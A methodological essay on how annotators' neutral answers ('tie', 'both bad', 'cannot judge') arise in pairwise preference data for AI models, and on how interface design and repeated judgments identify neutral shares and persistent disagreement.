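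The printed answer card had five options, with "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" or an equivalent in the middle. "Don't know" was not on the card, but interviewers recorded it if people volunteered it. Interviewers then asked anyone who picked the middle option whether they had no opinion, had an opinion "right in the middle", or meant something else. People who meant something else explained in their own words, and coders sorted their explanations where they could.

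| Question | No opinion | Opinion in the middle | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Genetically modified food | 69% | 26% | 5% |

Most of the middle answers were thus "hidden don't knows". Treating them as moderate opinions can also lead to wrong conclusions about how groups differ. Men initially seemed significantly more satisfied with the European Commission than women. When the analysts removed the hidden don't knows, the estimated difference shrank from 0.30 to 0.18 log-odds and was no longer significant, although the smaller sample explains part of the change.

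Sturgis and colleagues suggest that some people with no opinion chose the middle because they were embarrassed to say "don't know". Among respondents with no opinion about the European Commission, 46% of those who chose the middle were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who volunteered "don't know". Interest in science differed similarly for genetically modified food (36% against 24%), but the difference for nanotechnology was smaller and not statistically significant. People who follow a subject presumably feel that they ought to have a view on it. If people had chosen the middle mainly to save effort, the least interested should have chosen it most.

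That argument is incomplete because "don't know" takes no effort either. The comparison shows which of two easy answers is chosen by interested people, but it provides little evidence of how many people had an opinion and didn't make the effort to report it. A hurried respondent could also have answered "no opinion" in the follow-up.

Sturgis and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Neil Malhotra, Krosnick and Randall Thomas that provides better evidence on effort. The researchers asked people who had chosen the middle whether they leaned to one side. Accounting for those leanings did not make the measures more valid, so probably few of these people held firm opinions that they had not reported.

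A second experiment, in October 2008, put "don't know" on the card for a random half of a new sample. On the question about the European Commission, 24% chose the middle answer when "don't know" was offered and 25% when it wasn't. On the question about genetically modified food, the figures were 25% and 28%. Sturgis and colleagues found no effect on middle answers for either question. Most people who chose the middle still turned out to have no opinion. The extra "don't know" answers about the European Commission came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied.

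Wetzelhütter (2020), in *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?*, surveyed 1,282 people online about student participation and found that those who choose "don't know" may not hold a neutral opinion. Counting an annotator's "cannot say" as half a vote for each side would wrongly treat it as a moderate opinion.

### From surveys to annotation

Elkjær and Wlezien ran an experiment closer to annotation. They recruited 4,810 Americans through Prolific, an online platform that also supplied MultiPref's annotators. Participants said whether they supported or opposed each of eight policies, and a randomly chosen half could also answer "don't know". Everyone could skip questions.

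People offered a "don't know" option gave no opinion 15% of the time, almost always by choosing it. People without that option skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions. Use of "don't know" ranged from about 6% on the easiest issues to 38.5% on the estate tax. People who did badly on a short political quiz chose it about twice as often as people who did well.

Both lack of knowledge and effort saving would explain this pattern, but they imply different results when the "don't know" option is removed. If people chose it to avoid work, they should now report their real opinions, and the balance of support should stay the same. If they chose it because they knew nothing, they should guess, which would move the balance toward 50–50. On the estate tax, 39% of the least informed group wanted to keep the tax when they could say "don't know", compared with about half when they could not. This group's answers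 shifted similarly on an infrastructure bill (5.6 points) and abortion (7.2 points). Well-informed participants' opinions hardly changed on these issues.

On three of the eight issues, the least informed participants did not move toward an even split. They may have been saving effort or guessing from whatever came to mind. Across all participants and issues, the average shift was one point and not statistically significant. Neutral answers therefore seem to come from both lack of knowledge and effort saving, and lack of knowledge matters most on obscure subjects.

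The percentages from these surveys cannot be transferred to annotation. Sturgis and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which many people would have no opinion. An annotator can read both responses and usually form a preference about their tone or length right away. Embarrassment may also matter less without an interviewer present, although a paid annotator has other reasons not to admit ignorance.

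Annotators, however, could choose neutral to save effort more often than survey respondents do. A survey respondent answers each question once, whereas MultiPref's annotators labelled an average of 225 pairs each. Comparisons that depend on facts probably resemble these surveys most, because an annotator who knows nothing about the subject cannot form an opinion by reading more carefully.

### Disagreement between annotators

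Aggregated data can also look neutral when no annotator gave a neutral answer. If a tie counts as half a vote for each option, a pair that splits four annotators two against two scores 50%, the same as a pair that all four call a tie.

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement between annotators in MultiPref, where four annotators compare each pair, and in HelpSteer2, where three to five people score each response. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, and left out pairs on which everyone answered "tie" or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

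They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can belong to several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
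| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

Most of these are matters of taste or interpretation, which is hard to reconcile with the common assumption that disagreement is random noise. The exact shares are less certain, because three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same new samples of 50 pairs from each dataset (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect).

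These percentages are also shares of disagreements, so they do not show that 38% of neutral answers are about length. The same features could still lead a single annotator to answer neutrally. Someone who values both detail and brevity may be torn over a pair that divides other annotators. Someone who cannot spot a factual error may answer "tie" where an expert would pick a winner.

Standard reward models did not identify diverging pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict average scores on HelpSteer2 and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. It was 1.22 for diverging pairs and rose to 1.34 for those where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. The pattern was similar on MultiPref, where a language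 model used as a judge chose a winner in 74% of diverging pairs, 73% of agreed preferences and 43% of agreed ties.

Zhang and colleagues want a reward model to give two responses equal or nearly equal scores when annotators disagree about which is better. This would stop the model from strongly favoring the response one group prefers, but a model with a single score per response still couldn't distinguish a pair that people disagree about from a pair of equally good responses. Their alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each response, so two responses can have equal means while the variance shows that people disagree about them.

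The new model was tested on picking out strongly divided pairs, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, while every model that gives each response a single score fell below 0.5. The improvement is modest, and collecting several judgments per pair is still a more direct way to find out whether people disagree.

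### The seven processes compared

The table compares the four processes in this section with indifference, indistinguishability and conflict. "Effort" means more time and care from the same annotator, and "information" includes facts, instructions and expert help.

| Process | What drives it | What it depends on | Would more effort or information remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The options seem equally good, or nothing seems at stake | d near zero, and what the annotator cares about | No, unless it reveals a difference that matters to the annotator |
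| Indistinguishability | The difference is too small to notice | d, the annotator's discernment, and how alike the options look | Often, through closer reading or highlighted differences |
| Conflict | Strong reasons favour each option | The trade-off in the item and the annotator's priorities; d alone does not describe it | Effort may not help; a rule about priorities should |
| Lack of knowledge | The annotator lacks expertise or cannot check the facts | The annotator and the subject, with little dependence on d | Yes, if somebody knows or can find the answer |
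| Unclear criteria | "Better" or the prompt has several readings | The instructions and the item, with little dependence on d | Effort will not help; a clear definition should |
| Judging against a standard | Both options fail, or both pass | The absolute quality of each option and the annotator's strictness; d cannot express either | Usually not, but asking which is better or less bad can reveal a preference |
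| Effort saving, including avoiding responsibility | Comparing is tiring, or choosing feels risky | The annotator's motivation and ability, and the difficulty of the item; d matters indirectly because close pairs take more work | Effort removes it when the annotator was avoiding work; fear of blame calls for anonymity or reassurance |

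## Choosing the response options

Annotators will sometimes be torn, uninformed or tired, and the response options determine how much of this is visible in the data. The most basic decision is whether to allow a neutral answer.

### Whether to allow a neutral answer

Supporters of forced choice argue that weak preferences still carry information. If annotators who barely prefer A have to choose, they will pick A slightly more than half the time, and with enough answers this difference becomes detectable. Supporters also worry that people overuse a neutral option, as the least diligent respondents did in the survey experiments by Krosnick and colleagues.

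Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, generally recommend forced choice. Most of their examples concern image quality, measured in JODs, where a difference of 1 JOD means that 75% of observers pick the better image. They simulated an experiment on five images, each 1 JOD better than the last, and ran it 10,000 times with a "no preference" option and 10,000 times without. Simulated observers answered "no preference" when the difference fell below a threshold, which varied around an average of 0.7 JOD. The analysis counted each "no preference" answer as half a vote for each image.

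The no-preference option made the estimated distances more precise but consistently too small, and the bias was large enough to cancel the gain in precision. To see why, suppose A is one JOD better than B, each observer perceives that difference plus a bell-shaped error, and everyone has a threshold of 0.7 JOD. Then 58% choose A, 29% have no preference and 13% choose B.

| Design and analysis | A's share | Estimated distance |
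|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 75% | 1.00 |
| Neutral votes split in half | 73% | 0.90 |
| Neutral votes dropped | 82% | 1.37 |
| Neutral votes modelled with a threshold | not needed | 1.00 |

Calculating the last row takes two steps. If 58% of observers perceive a difference above the threshold t, the true distance d must be 0.3 above t. If 13% perceive a difference below −t, then d must be 1.7 above −t. So d − t = 0.3 and d + t = 1.7, which gives a distance of 1 and a threshold of 0.7.

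The bias therefore comes from the analysis, not the option itself. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk acknowledge that modelling the neutral votes could remove it, although they think this would require extra data from pairs of identical images. Their own software could not model ties, so they advise its users not to offer the option. In the example above, the ordinary votes are enough without this extra data, but only because a threshold produced every neutral answer.

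The gain in precision also weakens the argument about weak preferences. If people give a neutral answer when they perceive little difference, that answer is evidence that the difference is small. For two images of nearly equal quality and a threshold of 0.7, 100 answers with the neutral option give about as precise an estimate of the distance as 126 forced choices.

This calculation changes if some annotators choose "tie" to save effort. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators press "tie" without reading, and the other 70 compare the options and name a winner. If removing the button makes the 30 read, the designer gains 30 useful answers. If it makes them guess, their random answers shrink the measured margin between A and B to 70% of its true size. Precision depends on the square of that margin, so the 100 forced choices are only about as informative as 49 careful ones, fewer than the 70 the designer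 had before.

The survey evidence on guessing is mixed. Krosnick and colleagues found little sign of it, but Elkjær and Wlezien found it among their least informed participants on some issues. Forced choice is therefore easier to defend when everyone can see what matters, as with image quality, than when a comparison depends on specialist knowledge.

A neutral option can also change the split among people who still name a winner. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call the option controversial and cite work from sensory testing, where consumers compare foods. In the example above, the observers with no preference would have split 58 to 42 under forced choice, so removing them raises A's share of the decisive votes from 75% to 82%. If the same number had dropped out for reasons unrelated to the images, A's share would have stayed at 75%. A food company that switches from forced choice to a "no preference"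 option might therefore see its product's lead grow even though tastes haven't changed. The designer can measure the effect by offering the option to a random half of the annotators.

### How many kinds of neutral answer

| Options | What the labels leave unclear |
|---|---|
| A, B, tie | "Tie" can come from any of the seven processes |
| A, B, tie, both bad | "Tie" still covers conflict and lack of knowledge; "both bad" hides which answer is less bad |
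| A, B, both good, both bad | Two mediocre answers fit neither neutral label, and nor does "I don't know" |
| Graded scale with a midpoint | The midpoint has the same ambiguity as "tie", but weak preferences have their own label |
| Graded scale without a midpoint | "Slightly better" can mean a small difference, a hard trade-off or a guess |
| A, B, equal, cannot judge, skip | "Equal" may still include differences too small to notice, and conflict has no obvious place |

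Judge Arena, a site run by the company Atla, lets visitors compare evaluations written by AI judges. In *Add "both bad" option*, a discussion thread opened by ChuckMcSneed, an Atla representative defended offering only A, B and tie, arguing that these cover every possibility without overlapping. The representative said that adding "both bad" would invite "both good" and "both mediocre" as well, and that voting would take longer. One user objected that voters then had no way to penalise two judges that both gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to a response he thought deserved 2.

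The options "A is better", "B is better" and "tie" cover the possible answers to "which is better?", as long as "tie" includes annotators who cannot say. "Both bad" answers a different question, and it can be true at the same time as "A is better". A designer who needs both facts can ask which response is better and, separately, whether each one is acceptable. The comparison then needs only three options, and an annotator can reject both responses while still saying which is less bad.

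Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking site with four options: left, right, "both good" and "both bad". Users who think both responses are mediocre have to choose between "both good" and "both bad". The site records both neutral answers as 0.5, so the distinction doesn't affect the ranking.

Users can also skip a comparison on this site, but only before they see the responses. Skips therefore cannot depend on how good or how close the two responses are, though people may still skip some topics more often. If annotators can skip after reading, they will probably skip the hardest pairs, and the remaining data will make them look more decisive than they are. NVIDIA describes a tool that combines most of these ideas. It has a five-point scale from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B" with a tie in the middle, plus separate buttons for marking both outputs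 as bad and for skipping the match.

Graded scales answer part of the argument for forced choice, because they let annotators report a weak preference without making it look strong. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to rate one of two translations as "better" or "much better", or to call them "about the same". A worse translation loses one point, a much worse one loses two, and neither loses any if they are "about the same". Without that midpoint, the scale would be a forced choice with degrees, and an annotator who saw large advantages in both translations and couldn't decide between them would probably choose "better", which the analyst would misread as a small difference.

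Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, remains the best-known public example. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* introduces votes collected between April and July 2025, each recorded as a win for one model, a win for the other, "tie" or "both_bad". Arena's current guide, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (updated in September 2026), tells visitors to vote for the response they prefer and mentions no neutral button. The four options are probably still in use. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists no change to them, but its entries begin in May 2026, so they could have changed between July 2025 and then.

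Separate labels for "tie" and "both bad" let later analysts choose how to score each. *Human level representation?*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, quotes ranking code that scores both as 0.5. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of LMArena's data prepared for research, scores a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Neither scoring is right for every purpose, and a project that stored only "neutral" could not choose between them.

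### Merging "both bad" with "cannot judge"

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) used human annotators to check the automatic scoring in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, a study of whether misleading hints cause language models to give wrong answers. Annotators saw a task, its reference answer and two anonymous responses, and chose A, B, "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". The instructions reserved the last label for pairs that could not be judged reliably or in which both responses were wrong or malformed.

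Suppose the reference answer to a sum is 42 and the two responses are 40 and 41, so both models failed. In another pair, the task has two reasonable readings and the reference answer fits only one, so the task should be rewritten or removed. Both pairs get the same label, so nobody can tell from the labels alone how often both models failed or which tasks are faulty.

Annotators used the merged label for 8.3% of the 1,500 pairs and "tie" for another 36.5%. The merged label was somewhat more common when the task included a misleading hint (14.4%) than when it included no hint, a correct one or an irrelevant one (11% to 13%). Misleading hints may have caused more wrong answers, made some tasks harder to judge, or both, and the label does not show which.

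The merger probably did little harm in this study. Annotators had the reference answer, so few pairs should have been impossible to judge. Sun and colleagues also only wanted to know whether people and the automatic scorer ranked the models in the same order, and they counted both neutral labels as half a win for each side. In a project without reference answers, many more annotators will be unable to judge, and a merged label would make this look like a failure by both models.

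### Wording the neutral answer

The wording of a neutral button affects which annotators feel they can press it. "About the same" suits someone who sees little difference between two responses, but Idris was torn between two large differences and might choose a side to avoid saying something false. "Equally good" excludes two equally terrible answers. "No preference" describes the annotator's own taste, which is fine when comparing drinks but confusing when the task is to judge which answer is more accurate. "Cannot say" suits Joan, who knew no tenancy law, but not Marta, who could tell that the answers were equal.

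If the interface has only one neutral button, "neither is better than the other" or "I can't name a better one" will fit more of the annotators who don't have a preference to report. The second label is broader because it doesn't describe the answers themselves, so someone who lacks the knowledge to judge can honestly choose it. A broad label keeps people from choosing a side just because no other button fits, but it also combines more of the different reasons for a neutral answer, so it works best with a follow-up question.

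### Asking a follow-up question

A two-step design keeps the first question short and asks for a reason only afterwards. For answers to a user's question, it might look like this:

| Shown to | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Which answer would help this person more? | A; B; I can't name a better one |
| Annotators who chose A or B | How much better is it? | Slightly; clearly |
| Annotators who gave the neutral answer | What is the main reason? | I see no difference that matters; each is better in an important way and I can't decide; I don't know enough about the subject; the request or the instructions are unclear; I didn't compare them closely |
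| Annotators who gave the neutral answer (optional) | If you had to choose, which would it be? | A; B; I still can't choose |

The first reason covers both indifference and indistinguishability, because annotators cannot report a difference they have not noticed. Annotators will select the last reason less often than they actually save effort, since few people want to tell an employer that they skimmed. The list omits "both bad" because annotators judge whether each answer is acceptable in a separate question.

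Every annotator gets one required follow-up question, so that no one can skip it by naming a winner. If only neutral answers led to another question, annotators who wanted to finish quickly would soon learn to choose A or B instead.

A confidence rating is a simpler alternative. In the study by Sun and colleagues, annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 3 and could add a note about an unclear case. But Idris and Joan might both report a confidence of 1, and only the optional note would show that one was torn and the other did not know the law.

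The "if you had to choose" question recovers some of the information that forced choice would have collected. The designer should store the answer in its own column and leave the original neutral answer unchanged, because nobody can reconstruct neutral answers from forced choices. Anyone who later needs forced-choice data can combine the two columns.

These reluctant choices deserve less weight than ordinary votes, since Malhotra and colleagues found that asking survey respondents which way they leaned did not improve validity. Some may still be systematic, as people's choices between gift packages were in Slovic's study. When an annotator is torn, the choice may show which criterion matters more to that person.

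The extra questions should add only a modest amount of time. Suppose a comparison takes 60 seconds, 30% of answers are neutral and each extra question takes 4 seconds. The required follow-up adds 4 seconds to every comparison. The optional question, which follows only neutral answers, adds 1.2 seconds on average if everyone who sees it answers. Together they increase the time per comparison by about 9%. Asking whether each response is acceptable might add another 4 seconds. These times are guesses, and a small pilot would give better estimates.

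Detailed reasons take much longer to collect. Song and colleagues also had the translators mark and classify every error in the two translations, which took about three times as long per translation as the five-point scale. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.24 to 0.36 for English to German but barely changed for Chinese to English, from 0.24 to 0.25. They also found error marking more reliable for identifying translations of equal quality. That level of detail may be worth collecting for a sample of pairs, especially if the designer needs to know whether the ties are real.

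### What to tell annotators

Annotators need to know which qualities matter most. Sun and colleagues told theirs to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses were otherwise tied. A rule like this settles many trade-offs that could otherwise lead to neutral answers. It also makes the shares of neutral answers in two projects hard to compare if only one project had such a rule.

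Annotators also need to know how small a difference is worth reporting. Without guidance, one person will name a winner because of a misplaced comma, while another will do so only for a factual error. The instructions could say: "Name the better answer if you would expect to make the same choice tomorrow. Otherwise, use the neutral answer." Discussing a few borderline examples before annotation begins would help people apply the rule consistently.

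The instructions should also cover people who are unsure. Chiang and colleagues offered unsure voters "tie" and "both are bad", which add to the neutral share, and suggested continuing the conversation until a winner emerged. In a later post introducing the company, LMArena told people that they need not vote if they were unsure which answer was better, which may leave uncertain voters out of the data. Arena's *How It Works* now asks voters to choose the response they prefer but gives no advice for when they are unsure, so they have to guess whether to choose a tie.

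The consequences of a vote can also influence the answer. On LMArena in 2025, if a voter named a winner and continued the conversation, both of the next models received the winning response as context. After a tie or "both bad", each new model received the earlier response from its own side. On Scale AI's site, the conversation continues with the preferred response or, after a tie, with the response from the model the user was already talking to. A user who wants to build on one response therefore has a practical reason to name it, even if the other is just as good. In a paid task, a quality check that rejects neutral answers creates a similar incentive, so annotators should know in advance that an honest neutral answer will not cost them money.

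## What each kind of data can reveal

In the example of 100 judgments, 42 favoured A, 30 were neutral and 28 favoured B. If the interface had forced a choice, the file might contain 57 votes for A and 43 for B. Those 43 votes could come from people who firmly prefer B, have no preference, or would answer differently tomorrow. Saravanan and colleagues worked out which of these possibilities an analyst can tell apart with each kind of data. With forced choices alone, the analyst cannot tell them apart, however many people vote.

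### Three quantities for each pair

The model assumes that each annotator has lasting traits, such as values, tastes or a way of reading the instructions. It also assumes that someone who saw the same pair many times, and had no memory of their earlier answers, would choose A, B or neutral with fixed probabilities. Let a be the person's probability of a neutral answer, and m the probability of choosing A minus that of choosing B. Someone who picks A 60% of the time, B 30% and neutral 10% has a = 0.1 and m = 0.3.

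Three quantities then describe the pair:

- The neutral share, alpha, is the average of a across annotators.
- The directional preference, mu, is the average of m.
- The persistent disagreement, V, is the variance of m between annotators.

In the example, alpha is 0.30 and mu is 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14. V depends on how consistent each person is, which we can't tell from 100 single answers. Suppose the votes split evenly between A and B. If everyone would pick A half the time and B half the time, every m is 0, so V is 0. If half the people always pick A and the other half always pick B, every m is 1 or −1, so V is 1.

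A quantity is identified when unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value.

### What forced choices leave open

Suppose first that neutral annotators toss a fair coin when the interface makes them choose. A's share of the votes is then (1 + mu)/2, which gives 57% in the example. Neither alpha nor V appears in the formula, so forced choices identify mu and nothing else. A 50/50 split, for instance, has at least three explanations:

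| What the annotators are like | mu | alpha | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A half the time and B half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half always pick A and half always pick B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone is neutral and tosses a coin | 0 | 1 | 0 |

More votes will not help tell the three apart, because all three predict exactly the same data. A rule for choosing between two of them that picks the first 90% of the time when the first is true will also pick it 90% of the time when the second is true.

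Forced choices do put limits on alpha and V. Someone who is neutral with probability a has only 1 − a left to divide between A and B, so the size of m is at most 1 − a. Averaging over everyone gives the first limit:

alpha ≤ 1 − |mu|

Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is never larger than the size of m, so m² is also at most 1 − a. The average of m² equals mu² + V, which gives the second limit:

V ≤ 1 − alpha − mu²

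If mu is 0.14, alpha could be anything up to 0.86, and V could be as high as 0.98 if nobody is neutral. The limits are much tighter for a lopsided pair. If A wins 95% of the votes, mu is 0.9, alpha is at most 0.10 and V is at most 0.19. Forced choices are therefore least informative about close pairs, where an analyst has the most reason to wonder whether some annotators are neutral.

### When undecided people do not toss a fair coin

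If the 30 neutral annotators are forced to choose, A's share of the votes can range from 42%, if they all choose B, to 72%, if they all choose A. A can therefore win or lose depending on how they choose.

An analyst who sees only the 57% and knows nothing about how undecided people choose cannot tell which option more people prefer. If all 57 people who voted for A were neutral and the other 43 preferred B, mu would be −0.43. If all 57 preferred A and the other 43 were neutral, mu would be 0.57.

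Even when the bias of neutral annotators is known, A's share alone cannot determine both mu and alpha. If neutral annotators pick A 60% of the time, A's share is (1 + mu + 0.2 × alpha)/2. A share of 60% then fits both mu = 0.14 with alpha = 0.30 and mu = 0.20 with no neutral annotators.

Randomising the position of the two answers does not help if undecided people habitually pick the longer one, because an answer's length is the same in either position.

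In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) consider perception experiments in which people compare two stimuli and must guess when unsure. They argue that biased guesses distort the results, and that two-way answers cannot separate what people perceived from how they guessed. In their simulations, adding a third response for indecision gave more accurate estimates.

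*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* provides evidence against this account of the bias. It compares a model of biased guessing with one in which people are never undecided but require more evidence for one answer than for the other. The second model fitted better in 18 of 19 cases of biased choice, after a penalty for the first model's extra parameters. It also fitted better than a simpler version of the guessing model in all 19. If annotators behave this way, forced votes can be biased without anyone being neutral. This would not justify the fair coin, because A's share would still differ from what people's perceptions alone would produce.

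Language models may behave differently from people. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested them on questions about social bias, with and without the option "Prefer not to answer", and found that the option rarely moved their preferences by more than five percentage points. When models could decline but still answered, their choices closely resembled the ones they made when forced to choose.

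This might suggest that neutral answers, when forced, split in the same proportions as the others, but small shifts are weak evidence for that. In our example, even if the forced neutral answers split evenly, A's share would fall by only three points, from 60% to 57%. A better test would use lopsided pairs with many neutral answers. If half of the answers are neutral and the rest split 90 to 10, an even split of the neutral answers would produce a forced split of 70 to 30.

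A designer can run this test by offering the neutral option to a random half of the annotators. If A gets 42% and neutral gets 30% with the option, and A gets 57% without it, then A gains 15 points when annotators have to choose. Assuming the option does not otherwise change people's answers, those points come from annotators who would have answered neutral, and half of that group chose A.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call the same problem "forced choice selection effects" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They separate it from carelessness and from real differences in how people read a task. They suggest letting people select every answer they find reasonable, so that someone who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable can choose both. If that person were forced to pick one, their "yes" would look the same as a confident one.

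### Adding a neutral option

With a neutral option, alpha is the share of people who use it, and mu is A's share minus B's. Neither requires an assumption about coin tosses. V is still unknown, because two very different groups of people could have produced the example's 42, 30 and 28.

In the first group, every person would pick A 42% of the time, neutral 30% and B 28%, so V is 0. In the second group, 42 people always pick A, 30 are always neutral and 28 always pick B, so V is 1 − 0.30 − 0.14² = 0.68, its upper limit. Mixtures of the two groups produce every value in between. An analyst with one answer per person can choose among these values only by adding assumptions about how people arrive at their answers.

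The estimate of alpha also depends on people using the button as intended. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that the annotators on one pairwise task had tie rates ranging from 0% to 25.7%. Someone who never declares a tie may see differences that others miss, or may just dislike using the button. Annotators who declared more ties also agreed less with the consensus, which the paper cites as evidence that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. If so, the rate at which people press the button overstates how often they have no preference.

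A single neutral button identifies only the total number of neutral answers. In the example, the 30 neutral answers could all be ties, all be cases where the annotator finds the options incomparable, or be any mixture of the two. If the interface has a separate button for each, and 20 people press the tie button and 10 press the incomparable button, the data identify the split, but V can still be anywhere from 0 to 0.68.

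The two buttons record what people report, so they separate ties from incomparability only if people understand the distinction and apply it. Flanigan and Si give some reason for optimism, citing interviews and earlier studies in which people volunteered that they were undecided or torn. They also explain that the distinction is useful to anyone seeking a consensus, because indifference shows where people can be flexible and conflict shows which moral questions are difficult. But people who can describe a conflict in an interview may not choose the right button in a few seconds, and pressing "tie" to save effort will still count as a tie.

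### Asking the same person twice

To identify V, the designer has to show some annotators the same pair twice. The designer can code a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1, and multiply each person's two votes. The product is 1 if the person gave the same answer twice and −1 if they switched.

If a person's two answers are independent draws from the same probabilities, the product averages m² for that person. Across everyone it averages mu² + V. Subtracting mu² leaves V, which is the covariance between the first answer and the second:

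V = average product − mu²

Equivalently, V/2 is the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves. In the example with forced choices and a fair coin, two different people disagree 49% of the time. If everyone is alike, one person asked twice also switches 49% of the time, so V is 0. If the population consists of firm camps and permanently neutral people, only the neutral 30% ever switch, and they do so half the time. The average switching rate is then 15%, so the gap is 34 points and V is 0.68.

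The assumption that neutral people choose as if by a fair coin flip when forced matters here too. Suppose everyone is neutral, but when forced, half of them always pick the longer answer and half always pick the shorter. Their repeated votes would look like those of two groups with firm, opposite preferences, and the covariance would be 1 even though V is 0. Slovic's gift-package experiment suggests that such habits are plausible. Letting people give a neutral answer both times avoids the problem.

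| Data on the example pair | mu | alpha | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forced choice per person | 0.14 with a fair coin | 0 to 0.86 | 0 to 0.98 |
| Two forced choices per person | 0.14 with a fair coin | At most 0.98 − V, and never above 0.86 | Identified with a fair coin |
| One answer per person, neutral allowed | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0 to 0.68 |
| Two answers per person, neutral allowed | 0.14 | 0.30 | Identified |

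The last design also shows whether the same people are neutral each time. If everyone has an independent 30% chance of being neutral on each occasion, 9% of people will give two neutral answers, compared with 30% if the same 30% of people are always neutral and the rest never are. Joan, who knows no tenancy law, is likely to be neutral both times, while someone who was briefly distracted probably won't be.

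Rankings can provide some of the same information. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who call for richer feedback because two-way votes can mix the preferences of systematically different groups in a way that no later analysis can undo. When one person ranks three responses, the analyst knows that several comparisons came from the same person, which they can't learn from isolated votes.

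### Memory and changes of mind

The covariance equals V only if a person's lasting traits are the only link between their two answers. Memory can add another link. Suppose everyone has the same 57% chance of picking A, so V is 0, but half of the people remember their first answer and repeat it. The covariance is then 0.49, and the analyst would report a large lasting disagreement that does not exist. If people instead change their minds between sessions, the estimate of V will be too low.

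A long delay and some unrelated pairs in between should make annotators less likely to remember a repeated pair. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs after a long delay with the order of the responses reversed, and every repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Those annotators rated how similar two responses were, and such ratings may be more stable than preferences. The study also included pairs of identical responses. Pairs like these are a useful check on the neutral button, because anyone who picks a winner between identical responses is not using the button as intended.

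For estimating V from forced choices, it is better to randomise the order of the two answers independently each time a pair is shown than to reverse it on the repeat. An undecided person who always picks the left answer would switch answers on every reversed pair, which would make the estimate of V too low. With independent random orders, each of that person's choices is equally likely to be either answer, regardless of the previous choice.

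Real preferences can be quite unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to compare the same chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". In some of the remaining cases, they may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response. The percentages are rough because only ten people took part, but they suggest that a good part of what looks like disagreement between people comes from individuals answering inconsistently.

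*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found similar instability in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. One annotator rated the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The analysis focused on inconsistent ratings, so it does not show how common they are. According to the paper, annotators rarely judge the same output twice in the more widely used preference datasets. However large those datasets are, nobody can calculate V from them without further assumptions.

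### How many answers are needed

Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee a correct decision about whether alpha and V are above chosen thresholds. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any of these quantities and its threshold, Q the number of pairs, and δ the acceptable chance of any mistake. For each pair, it is enough to have:

- (2/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) answers with a neutral option
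- (32/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) repeated forced choices, meaning two votes from the same person
- (128/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) single forced choices

Suppose alpha and V are both 0.30 for one pair, both thresholds are 0.15, and δ is 5%. The formulas give 426 answers with a neutral option, 6,809 repeated choices, and 27,236 single choices. No annotation project would collect that many for one pair.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. With 100 answers, the estimate of alpha will usually be within 0.09 of the truth. With 100 repeated choices and an accurate value for mu, the estimate of V will usually be within about 0.19. So a modest sample can measure alpha reasonably well, but measuring V precisely for a single pair takes many repeated choices.

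Small samples also bias V downward, because random error in the estimate of mu makes the squared estimate too large on average. With ten single forced choices, the bias in our example would be about 0.10. The paper provides a correction.

Estimating the average V across a dataset takes far fewer votes per pair. Suppose 1,000 pairs each receive two forced votes from one person and one from another. If different people disagree on 45% of the pairs and the same person switches on 30%, the average V is 2 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 0.30, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1 if different annotators judge different pairs. This gives a designer a fair idea of how much disagreement is persistent, but not which pairs it comes from.

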